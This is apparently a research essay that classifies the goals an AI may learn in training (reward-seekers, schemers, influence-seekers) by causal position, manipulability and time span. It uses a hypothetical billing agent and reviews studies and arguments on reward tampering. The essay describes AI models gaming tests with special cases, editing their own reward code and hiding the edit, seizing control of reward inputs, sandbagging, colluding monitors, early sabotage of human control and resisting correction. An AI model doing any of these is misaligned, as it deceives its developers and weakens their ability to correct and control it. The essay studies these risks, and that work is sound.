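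Mallen calls an AI with any of these goals a *fitness-seeker*, defined as an AI that "terminally pursues influence through deployment or something close causally upstream". Pursuing something terminally means wanting it for its own sake. The definition covers reward-seekers, influence-seekers and models that want a high return on each individual action. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the same family more loosely, as misaligned motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations.

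A schemer wants something further downstream, which it can get by being selected. If it wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the world, a standard example of an arbitrary goal, then it wants power, and to get power it wants to be deployed with its motivation intact. Its goal is further downstream than the influence-seeker's only while selection is its best route to that goal. A schemer that could copy its weights to an outside server or bargain with its developers might get what it wanted without being selected.

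Schemers and influence-seekers are hard to tell apart in practice. In the graph, a schemer wants influence as a means to something else, while an influence-seeker wants it for its own sake, but both have reason to pass the developers' inspection. Redwood Research considers a model that wants influence throughout deployment the kind of fitness-seeker most similar to a schemer, and distinguishes typical cases of the two mainly by how far ahead the model plans.

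A single word, such as "power", can also name goals on both sides of the reward. Long-term power is downstream because the model gains it by being deployed. But an agent can also gain power during a coding task by gathering resources, such as extra computing time. These resources are upstream of the reward because they may help the agent pass more tests.

### Goals on a side branch

The reward in the log file is harder to place. The log entry is a copy of *R*, so it is one step downstream of *R*, the same number of steps as influence in deployment. However, no arrow leads from the log entry to the update.

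If the billing agent can't write to the log, it can raise the logged number only by raising *R*. An agent with this goal would then pass the tests, write a report that scores well, and gain influence, just as a reward-seeker would. An agent that can edit the entry may instead leave the bug in place and earn only 0.3, and training would then weaken that behaviour. Whether training favours the goal therefore depends on what the agent can do, even though the goal is about the logged number in both cases.

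In ordinary training, the logged number and the pattern's influence rise and fall together because *R* causes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, correlated simultaneous quantities have earlier common causes, and become independent once those causes are held fixed. But if the log entry is always an exact copy of *R*, nobody could tell from the training records that *R* is the common cause, since holding the entry fixed would make *R* look just as irrelevant. To find out, someone has to change the entry and leave *R* alone. So screening off can place a goal on the graph only if one already knows which way the arrows run, or can intervene to find out.

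Mallen and Shlegeris mention a stranger case, an AI that wants certain patterns of activity in its own network. These patterns accompanied success during training, much as happiness accompanies some useful things in human life, but they neither cause selection nor result from it. Such an AI would usually behave like other fitness-seekers, but it would accept an offer to have the patterns produced directly.

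The benefit to users may also be on a side branch. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a company that wants its AI to speed up AI research over many years. The company can't wait years to compute a reward, so it has evaluators judge whether each piece of work looks like progress. The progress itself might become the AI's goal. It happens too late to affect the reward, and the reward doesn't cause it. The two are correlated because the developers designed the judgments to track progress.

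For the billing agent, the equivalent is that customers receive correct bills next quarter. The program causes both these bills and the reward, so the bills resemble the log entry on the graph, but their connection to the reward is much less dependable. The log entry matches *R* on every task unless someone tampers with the log, whereas the bills match only as far as the tests cover the payments customers actually make. The agent that wrote special cases received a reward of 1.45 while customers kept paying twice.

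The model will serve some users only if the developers deploy it. Benefit to these users is downstream of selection, like the schemer's paperclips. A model that cared about those future users would have a reason to protect its influence during training, if necessary by exploiting faulty tests so that its good values survived. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that developers could in theory intend such a goal, and that training would favour it for the same reason it favours scheming. When a reader raised the case of a well-meaning schemer, Mallen replied that even a roughly aligned one would be a serious concern because it would resist correction.

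So goals about outcomes in the world can lie in either direction from the reward. Correct bills for today's customers, good service for tomorrow's and a planet full of paperclips are all such goals, but they are in different places on the graph. We learn little about a goal from its distance from the reward unless we also know the direction.

The graph provides a partial order, in which one referent comes before another only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The program comes before the test result, which comes before the reward. The graph does not order the test result relative to the reward model's score, the log entry relative to influence in deployment, or next quarter's bills relative to the reward.

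### What counts as close

Another problem with counting arrows is that the count depends on who draws the graph. Redwood Research inserts the return on each action between the reward and influence in deployment. One could also insert the advantage, the change to the weights and the developers' decision to release the model. With all four nodes in between, influence would be five arrows from the reward instead of one, though the training would be the same.

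Adding nodes to the graph doesn't change the order along a path, since the test result *T* still comes before the reward *R* however many stages lie between them. But it does make counting steps an unreliable way to compare goals on different branches. If the training system rescales the reward model's score *S* before adding it to the reward, a graph that includes the rescaling as a node puts *S* two steps from *R* and leaves *T* at one. That extra step is no reason to think that a goal about the score is less like reward-seeking.

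Mallen partly meets this objection by defining something as close to selection if it explains much of the variation in selection through a mechanism with few nodes. The billing agent's reward formula shows what the first half of this definition adds. If selection is proportional to reward, half of all rollouts pass the tests, and the reward model's score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is independent of the test result, then the variance of *T* is 0.25 and the variance of 0.5 *S* is about 0.021. The test result therefore explains 92 percent of the variation in reward and the score explains 8 percent, although both are one step away.

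These shares change as the agent improves. Once it passes the tests in 98 percent of rollouts, the variance of *T* falls to about 0.02, and the test result explains only 48 percent of the variation in reward. By this measure, the tests have become less close to selection during training, even though the graph and the reward formula haven't changed. Closeness in this sense therefore depends partly on the current mix of tasks and attempts. The definition still needs its second half, which counts nodes, because a full description of the agent's actions would also explain nearly all the variation in reward.

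The definition also doesn't specify how close to the reward a goal must be to count. Redwood Research excludes hard-coding answers to faulty tests because it considers this too far upstream to be fitness-seeking, but it applies much of its analysis of reward-seekers to models that pursue a rough sense of scoring well on the task. A general wish to pass the tests falls between the two. This wish would be hard to distinguish from a wish for reward in an agent trained with tests alone, but it would explain only a small part of what training selects in an agent trained with many different graders.

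## Ordering goals by how easily their object can be manipulated

The billing agent may be able to raise the reward in the log file by typing a new number, but it can't make the billing program work without repairing it. So another way to order its possible goals is by how much it can raise each goal's object through actions that don't advance the intended outcome. This makes it possible to compare objects on different branches of the causal graph, though the order depends on what the agent can do.

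### The billing agent's goals by this measure

A simple version of the measure compares three rollouts. In the first, the agent leaves the bug in place and admits it. In the second, it repairs the bug and describes the repair accurately. In the third, it does whatever raises the referent most while customers still pay twice. Then

manipulability = (third − first) / (second − first).

At 0, the agent gains nothing unless it helps customers. At 1, it can gain as much without the repair as with it, and above 1, it can gain more without the repair. The table uses the rewards from the earlier examples and assumed reviewer approval rates of 10 percent for an admitted failure, 50 percent for a well-disguised special case, and 90 percent for a real repair.

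| Referent | Bug left and admitted | Bug repaired | Best result with the bug still there | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer's approval | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tests passing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward used in the update | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Reward model's score | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Reward in a writable log file | 0.3 | 1.4 | 100 | 91 |

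Here the agent can manipulate the reward model's score more easily than the reward used in the update, even though the score is further upstream. It can raise the score with words alone, but most of the reward depends on passing the tests.

How easily an agent can manipulate the task as written depends on the wording. If the ticket requires that no customer's statement show a double charge, the agent can hide the second charge and still take the money. The ticket is also a file, so an agent whose goal is to satisfy whatever is written in it might edit the file.

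The measure is useful only when developers expect the goal's object to track the intended outcome. For example, an AI that makes paperclips without helping any customers isn't manipulating the paperclips.

### Causal influence diagrams

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing what that process was built to reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) work out which kinds of agent have a reason to do it. Like Gao, they separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and they don't count most gaming as tampering, such as writing special cases for the tests.

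Causal influence diagrams are causal graphs with three kinds of node: the agent's decisions, the quantities it tries to maximise, and everything else. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. So it can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a quantity it tries to maximise. If the billing agent can write to the test script, a path runs from its edits through the script and the test result to the reward.

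A path is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. For example, an agent gains nothing by editing a script that already passes everything.

The agents in this analysis are designed to maximise some quantity. The analysis can therefore show which goals would give a capable agent a reason to tamper, but not which goal a language model will acquire in training.

### Which agents have a reason to tamper

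The main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time *t* is

*R*ₜ = *a*ₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b*ₜ × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so *a* should be 1 and *b* should be −1. At the start, the function rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also switch *a* and *b* between −1 and 1 by stepping on two tiles.

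A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so its best plan is to set both values to 1 and collect everything.

A different design judges future states by the reward function it has *now*. Let θₜ be the values of *a* and *b* at time *t*. At time *k*, this agent maximises the sum of *R*(state at *t*; θₖ) over future times, while the standard agent maximises the sum of *R*(state at *t*; θₜ). Stepping on a tile changes later values of θ but not θₖ, so it doesn't make any future state look better to this agent. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an analysis of human override, Everitt and other co-authors had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function.

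This design may still resist correction. If the agent foresees that a corrected reward function would make it collect diamonds later, it has a reason to avoid the user so it can keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current goal will govern all its later actions. This variant has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and then gathers diamonds.

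Another design treats what the user wants as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as possible. It can't change what the user wants by stepping on a tile. But it has an incentive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent also needs an accurate account of how corrections relate to what the user wants, and without one it may dismiss a valid correction.

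These designs do not prevent tampering with inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in that view of the goal area. The agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A standard agent covers its whole view with them and walks to the goal area. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, much as the cleaning robot judged its plans by its world model. A taped picture then earns nothing. But if the reward function interprets some belief states incorrectly, the agent has a reason to enter those states.

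The results also depend on less obvious conditions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The designs also do not correct a badly specified reward function. A billing agent that uses the current test script to evaluate future outcomes has no reason to edit the script, but it still has an incentive to write special cases that pass the tests.

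### When the judgment is hypothetical

The diagrams also help explain why an agent has more reason to interfere when its goal is about a concrete process than when it is about a hypothetical judgment. If the billing agent wants the reviewer's actual approval, a path runs from its actions through the reviewer's state of mind to the verdict, and it may gain by flattering the reviewer or getting a more lenient one assigned. If it instead wants the verdict this reviewer would have given last Monday, nothing it does to the reviewer today can change that verdict.

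Everitt and colleagues describe an agent of this kind. It predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. The agent would therefore gain nothing by switching the values on the tiles.

This keeps the agent from gaining by manipulating the reviewer, but the agent can still gain by manipulating the evidence, such as by writing a report that would have misled last Monday's reviewer. The agent must also work out what the reviewer would have thought, and it may use objectionable means to find out.

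An agent's developers may be unable to correct a judgment that the agent can't influence. An agent with a fixed goal might ignore a real update from the user. The agent that follows the hypothetical reward function might do the same if the user would not have made that update under the harmless policy.

### Can an agent tell the outcome from the signal?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent will discover that it can manipulate its reward. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses *distal model* for the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box, and *proximal model* for the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera reads.

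As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two hypotheses fit the agent's data equally well. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will abandon the distal model. The best plan under the proximal model is to gain lasting control of the camera's input and prevent anyone from interfering.

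The argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so weighs the cost of an experiment against the value of what it would learn.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. A test that separates the two models is cheap.
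5. The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some course of action would secure control of the reward.
6. It can defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 units of reward per step by doing its job, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the proximal model is right, in which case it could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera. Over 1,000 steps, learning whether the model is right is worth up to 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2 units, so a test is worthwhile if it gives up less reward than that. Over five steps, or with a probability of one in a billion, the agent has little reason to run the test.

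In an article for The Decoder, an AI news site, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. This conclusion depends on all six assumptions, and Cohen accepts that some of them can fail.

For example, a chess program probably avoids the third one, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell. A coding agent built on a language model is less protected, because the language model already contains information about computers and how developers train models.

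Developers might press a button whenever the reward is wrong, to try to teach the agent that a manipulated reading doesn't count. Cohen replies that a slightly more complicated proximal model still fits, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He is open to the idea that many such complications could eventually make the proximal model too implausible to consider.

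Turner challenges an earlier step in the argument, objecting that reward need not become a trained model's goal. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent must use its early attempts at each game to find out what scores points, so it has to treat the observed score as evidence about what it should be doing. He thinks an agent could hardly be much better than people at earning reward in general without trying to. Where others would say a chess program simply wants to win, Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning, and he considers the two descriptions equivalent.

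The piece of paper shows the agent where its reward comes from. How this affects what the agent pursues depends on whether it treats reward as the final authority on its goal. An agent that wants reward, and was unsure of its source, will then pursue the number the camera reads. But an agent that already wants the world to be good learns only that its reward signal is easy to manipulate, which gives it no reason to want anything else. Cohen describes every goal as a belief about reward, which makes this second possibility harder to see.

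The billing agent also can't run the equivalent of the paper test on *R*, because only the training algorithm receives *R*. It does see test results and users' replies, and Cohen's argument would apply to either one if the agent took it as evidence about its goal. His example is a chatbot that learns to aim at replies such as "perfect, that's great", and then has an incentive to control what reaches its microphone. He also expects agents that can't see any reward after deployment to be of limited use in some settings.

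Cohen has proposed designs that violate particular assumptions. A pessimistic agent avoids the risky experiment because it judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models of the world, and defers to a human mentor when every option looks bad. A *quantilizer* imitates a person but selects from the best-scoring fraction of what that person might do, so it depends on accurate imitation. If the imitator assigns one chance in a million to actions that no person would take, a quantilizer that selects the best trillionth of behaviour can choose one of them.

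### Tampering by language models

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a language model that learned easy forms of manipulation would go on to harder ones. The model was trained on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming. In early tasks it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. It was then tested on a task it had not trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its own reward.

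The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop the earlier, milder gaming reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

So the training generalised to a more manipulable object. But the tampering occurred in only about 0.14 percent of trials, which makes it weak evidence of a stable goal of getting a high reward. A readiness to edit any file if doing so makes the work look better would also explain the tampering.

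Training on an easily manipulated reward can produce much higher rates of manipulation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action always secures an expected reward of 1, and honest work never yields more than some *r* below 1. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves that the manipulating action then beats any honest action by at least 1 − *r*, however much the agent discounts the future, as long as the manipulation stays available.

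The paper then describes training two small language models on sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarisation. When the models' own grades served as their reward, average reward on summarisation rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With an external grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since models whose grades did not affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. The inflation was much smaller on sentiment, where the right answer is clearer. A model did not need to think about reward to produce these results, because a habit of always giving itself full marks would earn the same reward.

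*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of older grid-based safety tests for language models. In one, an agent should water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head, which makes all of them look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden reward, based on the tomatoes it actually watered, of 3.41. This is consistent with the model manipulating its inputs, but the prompts explained neither the task nor the reward, so it may not have understood what it was doing. In another test, a model earned a high safety score for not resisting a shutdown tile because it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on such tasks, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened.

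In a more realistic setting, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that had learned to hack real coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that reward hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved, and that some have caused incidents outside the laboratory.

### How the order changes with ability and access

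*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that more capable agents are better at discovering flaws in their rewards. An agent's capability therefore affects the ranking of goals as well as the amount of hacking. Suppose the billing agent can try to overwrite the reward register with 100, and gets a reward of 0 if it fails. With a 1 percent chance of success, the attempt has an expected reward of 1, which is less than the 1.45 the agent can get by writing special cases, so the register's manipulability stays at 1.05. With a 10 percent chance, the expected reward is 10 and the register's manipulability rises to 8.8, above the 1.5 for the reward model's score.

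The order can also change even if the agent's ability stays the same. If the developers remove its permission to write to the log, the logged reward becomes no easier to manipulate than the reward used in the update. If the reviewer gets better tools and approves disguised special cases only 20 percent of the time, the manipulability of approval falls from 0.5 to about 0.13.

Adding a grader does not always help, because the model may learn to fool the new grader too. For instance, if developers penalise whatever a monitor flags, hacks that the monitor misses receive more reward than those it catches. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes using the monitor only to decide which of the model's parameters to update, so that its output is never part of the reward.

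Carlsmith expects a reward-seeker to seize control of the reward process if it gets the chance, but says developers can deny it that chance as long as their security keeps pace with the model's abilities. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. A model whose goal is a high number in the register may therefore behave just like one whose goal is for its tests to pass, until a new ability or permission gives it access to the register.

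## Ordering goals by the span of time they cover, and where the three orderings disagree

A third ordering sorts goals by the span of time they cover, usually measured in episodes. For example, two billing agents could both want a high reward in the register, one only for the repair it is making now and the other for every repair that any copy of the model will ever make. The second agent therefore has a reason to care whether the developers keep using the model.

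### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for not optimising. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update to the weights responded to anything that happened after July 1.

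A model's goal can still extend further in time than this pressure does. If training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, a model whose goal is to collect coins over all time may score as well as one whose goal covers only those ten minutes. Similarly, events a trillion years away have never affected natural selection, yet some people try to influence them.

The two kinds of episode can also differ in unexpected ways. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), simple agents played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 0.5 at the current step and raised it by 1 at the next. An agent averaged 0 per step if it always cooperated and −0.5 if it always defected. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current step's reward, so each step looked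 like a separate episode, and a learner that treated it as one should have defected.

Agents trained with a plain policy-gradient algorithm, which is in the same family as the group-average method, almost always did defect. A similar example of Carlsmith's helps explain why. Each day an agent either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. On a good day, when the previous agent cooperated, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns 11. On a bad day, when the previous agent defected, they earn 0 and 1. Carlsmith wonders whether good days might reinforce cooperation, since even a cooperator then earns more than it expected. But if good and bad days are equally common whichever action the agent takes, and the average reward is 5.5, cooperation has an advantage of +4.5 on good days and −5.5 on bad ones. That averages −0.5, while defection averages +0.5. The algorithm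 reinforces defection because it gives today's action no credit for tomorrow's reward.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that habitually cooperates tends to score well because it cooperated a moment earlier. Selection between learners can therefore favour a sacrifice that the updates within each learner discourage.

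Even without this outer selection, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Cooperating mostly earns such an agent 0 during stretches when it usually cooperates, and defecting mostly earns it −0.5 during stretches when it usually defects. Its estimates for defection can therefore be no higher than those for cooperation.

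Moving learners between copies of the environment brought cooperation close to the baseline, because the benefit of each sacrifice went to a different learner. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender change its users' interests faster.

The agents were tiny, some with a single adjustable parameter, so a language model might not learn the same thing. But the results show that developers can't make a model indifferent to the future just by calling something an episode. Developers of language models also select between training runs and methods. Carlsmith expects these outer loops of selection to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, though he recommends checking the details of each training process.

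Even the incentivized episode has unclear boundaries. An overseer might reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise a company's profits in five years. If the overseer judges well enough, the model may get the most reward by caring about long-term profit. Carlsmith concedes that it is natural to say training pushes the model toward that goal, but he still classifies it as a beyond-episode goal, because the updates respond to predicted profits, not actual ones. One reader objected that the concept is confused, and that Carlsmith had ruled out by definition something that may only be rare. The example gives the objection some force, because the incentivized episode covers only the consequences that can affect the updates, while training may favour a goal that concerns much later ones.

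An episode consists of the actions that share a reward, so it need not match a transcript, as Redwood Research points out. If the developers ask the billing agent to confess any shortcuts in its repair and reward its answer separately, the confession is a new episode. If ten agents work on one program and share one reward, their ten transcripts form one episode.

### What changes when a goal ends with the episode

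If a model's goal ends with the episode, nothing the developers do afterwards can affect whether the model achieves it. So if an honest test offers the model high reward for breaking the billing program, the risk of being retrained gives it no reason to refuse.

This doesn't depend on wanting reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has learned to follow its curiosity during the episode, even when that is harmful or dishonest. Given the chance, it would follow its curiosity openly and accept a negative reward. A model that wants to follow its curiosity over all time may instead behave well until the developers stop watching. So whether a model hides what it wants can depend more on the time its goal covers than on what the goal is about.

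The span of a goal also affects what a model has reason to plan. Suppose no AI could seize control of its reward process for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episode ends before then would gain nothing by preparing to seize control. If it learned that other AIs were preparing to do so, and reporting them earned reward, it would report them.

A model's goal also affects whether it has reason to hide its abilities. Carlsmith's example is a request to hack a particular computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. The developers may have no idea how to do this, but they can easily see whether the banana is there and reward success. A model that wants reward on the episode therefore has no reason to hold back. A schemer might pretend to be unable to do it, because it would rather the developers underestimated it.

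Work that the developers can't check well is a problem with either model, but the flaws would differ. Carlsmith compares software written to impress a supervisor who knows little about programming with software written to embezzle from the company unnoticed. A reward-seeker mostly has reason to produce the first kind, provided that any later benefit falls outside its episode. Carlsmith calls the second kind of sabotage *early undermining* when an AI does it to weaken human control before the AI can escape.

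These advantages shrink as episodes get longer. A model with a year-long episode may hide its aims for months if the developers could otherwise shut it down before the year ends. Redwood Research therefore thinks it matters how long a model *believes* its episode is once it has access to powerful tools. A model that treats its whole deployment as one episode has time for longer plans than a model rewarded after each bug fix.

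A model's goal may also extend past the end of the episode. If a model wants the number stored for this episode never to change, it has a reason to protect the database indefinitely. Carlsmith warns that developers could encourage this by editing past rewards. They might do so for a good reason, such as teaching the agent to plan further ahead. They could reward it at once with their best guess, then correct the number as customers' complaints came in. But if those corrections also change the weights, each one lengthens the incentivized episode.

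### From a single action to lasting influence

The narrowest reward-like goal covers one action. In basic policy-gradient training, the algorithm reinforces the action at time *t* in proportion to its return,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t* and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high *G*ₜ for the action it is taking now.

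Suppose the billing agent can receive rewards at three successive steps, and γ is 0.5. A quick patch earns 1 immediately and nothing later. A careful investigation earns 0, 0 and then 3. The investigation has the higher total, but its return at the first step is 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, while the patch's is 1. A return-on-the-action seeker therefore chooses the patch, and a model whose goal is the highest total reward investigates. With γ = 1, the investigation's return is 3 and the patch's is 1, so both models investigate.

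Discounting alone doesn't create conflicts between an episode's actions, because with this formula the remaining rewards rank the same at a later action as at an earlier one. Conflicts can come from other features of training, such as separate limits on how far an update can change each action's probability.

The difference disappears when a model receives a single reward at the end and the discount factor γ is 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with human ratings, describes this value of γ as common. Redwood Research suggests that developers might deliberately produce return-on-the-action seekers by adding an approval score to each step. It considers this goal less plausible when each action is a single token, because the model has little room to compute what would benefit that token.

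Such a model might be safer because it couldn't accomplish much in any single action. To take control of the reward system, it would have to cooperate across several actions, and at the last one it could keep the benefit for that action alone. If it foresaw this during the earlier actions, it would have no selfish reason to take the risk. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller whom a driver will rescue only if the traveller really will pay on reaching town. Redwood Research doesn't find this protection very reassuring, because once the model controls the rewards, it can repay the earlier actions while giving up almost nothing for the current one. Even a slight regard for its other actions could therefore be enough to make it cooperate.

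The next goal in the ordering covers every action in the episode but nothing beyond it. The effect of this limit is clearest when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that wants reward only on its own episode gains nothing from the other copy's success, so it reports misbehaviour as long as it expects a reward for doing so. This incentive weakens when an attack is too subtle for the developers to recognise even after a report.

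A wider goal also counts the reward of other copies, perhaps every model with the same weights. A monitor with this goal may keep quiet if a report would lead the developers to close a loophole that all the copies use. "Span of time" is an imperfect label for this kind of width, because a thousand copies can run at the same moment. A goal that covers all of their rewards today but none next month includes more copies, but less time, than a goal that covers only one model's own reward over a year-long episode.

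An influence-seeker's goal usually extends to the end of the selection it faces, such as the next training update or the whole deployment. Redwood Research suggests that the goal may later extend further. Once developers have deployed the model and stopped training it, it has little more influence to gain in the near term. If it had a faint interest in its influence years later, that interest could then account for more of its choices.

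### How likely are reward-seekers to look beyond the episode?

A 2026 analysis by one researcher addresses this question for models that seek reward for its own sake, starting from a model's idea of itself. Pretraining text tends to refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one thing, and some developers then train the model to have a consistent character. A model that begins to seek reward may therefore seek it for everything that shares its name or weights.

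A little evidence supports this. Researchers built a model to exploit flaws in its rewards and asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier, although nobody was going to apply it to that episode. But the model was designed to misbehave, and it may have been aiming at something other than reward for later copies.

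Training could narrow such a goal if episodes affect one another. Suppose the billing agent earns 1 for admitting to a special case in its separate confession and 0.4 for denying it, but an admission leads the developers to close a loophole worth 0.05 on each of the next hundred tasks. A model that counts only the present episode admits to the special case, while one that counts all of them denies it, giving up 0.6 now to save 5 later, and training penalises the denial. Agents that share a codebase face a similar choice if each is rewarded for its own part of the work, since helping another agent then takes time from its own task. A model might also waste actions leaving hints for later copies or trying to influence a future evaluator.

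If episodes are isolated, these penalties largely disappear and the wider goal may survive by default. The analysis suggests that most current training isolates episodes, but that they will interact more as developers train agents to work together.

A model with the wider goal could also try to protect it by giving up reward for other copies during training, so that the updates don't change its goal. The analysis gives several reasons to doubt that this would usually work. The two goals are so similar that a small change to the weights might turn one into the other, perhaps just by changing what the model counts as itself. Opportunities to help other copies are also common in training, so the model must keep resisting them, whereas a model that wants paperclips can rarely make any during training and so has less to resist. And a model that cares about all copies only for the next few days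 has no reason to resist changes that take effect later.

Other pressures favour models that guard the wider goal. These models have a reason to pass the developers' inspections, whereas a model whose goal covers only the current episode has no reason to seek deployment. A narrow goal might also widen after deployment, for example through notes that one copy of the model leaves for another. The model may not resist this change, since a slightly wider goal barely affects what it does in the current episode.

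Among reward-seeking models in the near future, the researcher assigns 55 percent to reward-seeking that ends with the episode, 25 percent to reward-seeking that extends beyond the episode and guards itself, and 20 percent to reward-seeking that extends beyond it but does not guard itself. These figures do not estimate how common reward-seekers will be. They are one person's judgment and depend heavily on a guess about how much future training episodes will interact. Because the two wider goals together receive 45 percent, finding a reward-seeker would not by itself justify assuming that its goal is short-term.

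Existing measurements don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which found o3 moving toward its grader's preferences, counts both as reward-seeking. Under oversight, both motives lead the model to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Retraining might distinguish them. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up list of research questions, the strongest case for expecting a reward-seeker to resist retraining concerns models that please their overseers now to accomplish something later.

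### Comparing the three orderings

The table places nine possible goals of the billing agent in all three orderings. We still assume that the tests are weak and the agent can write to the log file. "Before" and "after" refer to order in the causal graph, where the agent's actions lead to the reward, which leads to influence in deployment.

| Referent | Causal position | Ease of raising it without helping customers | Span |
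|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bills next quarter | Side branch that shares a cause with the reward | Very hard | Months past the episode |
| Tests passing | One step before the reward | Easy | This episode |
| The reviewer's actual approval | Side branch, unless the reviewer sets the reward | Moderate | Until the verdict |
| The verdict last Monday's reviewer would have given | Not an event in the graph | The standard is fixed, but a report can mislead | This piece of work |
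| Return on one action | Between the reward and influence | About as easy as the reward | One action and the rewards that follow it |
| Reward used in the update | The reference point | Easy | This episode |
| Reward in the log file | One step after the reward, on a side branch | Trivial | This episode, or indefinitely if the entry must stay high |
| Reward for all copies over all time | Later rewards depend on continued use of the model | At least as easy as the reward, with more opportunities | Unlimited |
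| Influence in deployment | One step after the reward | Depends on the developers' inspections | Through deployment |

The logged reward shows why the first two orderings can't replace each other. It is only one step from the reward, but an agent that pursues it and can edit the log entry has less reason to earn the reward itself. This ease of manipulation puts the goal at a disadvantage in training, but also makes it troublesome wherever it survives.

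The orderings disagree in a different way about a goal that depends on a hypothetical verdict. Suppose one agent wants today's reviewer to approve of its report, and another wants its report to be one that last Monday's reviewer would have approved. Both care equally about evaluation, so a classification by subject would put them together. Yet the second agent can't flatter or replace its reviewer. Its goal also has an unusually firm end, because nothing that happens next year can change what the reviewer would have thought last Monday. By contrast, an agent that wants a stored reward to stay high never finishes protecting it, since someone could edit the number next year. But a model that wanted all its future work to meet last Monday's standard would also have a goal with an unlimited span.

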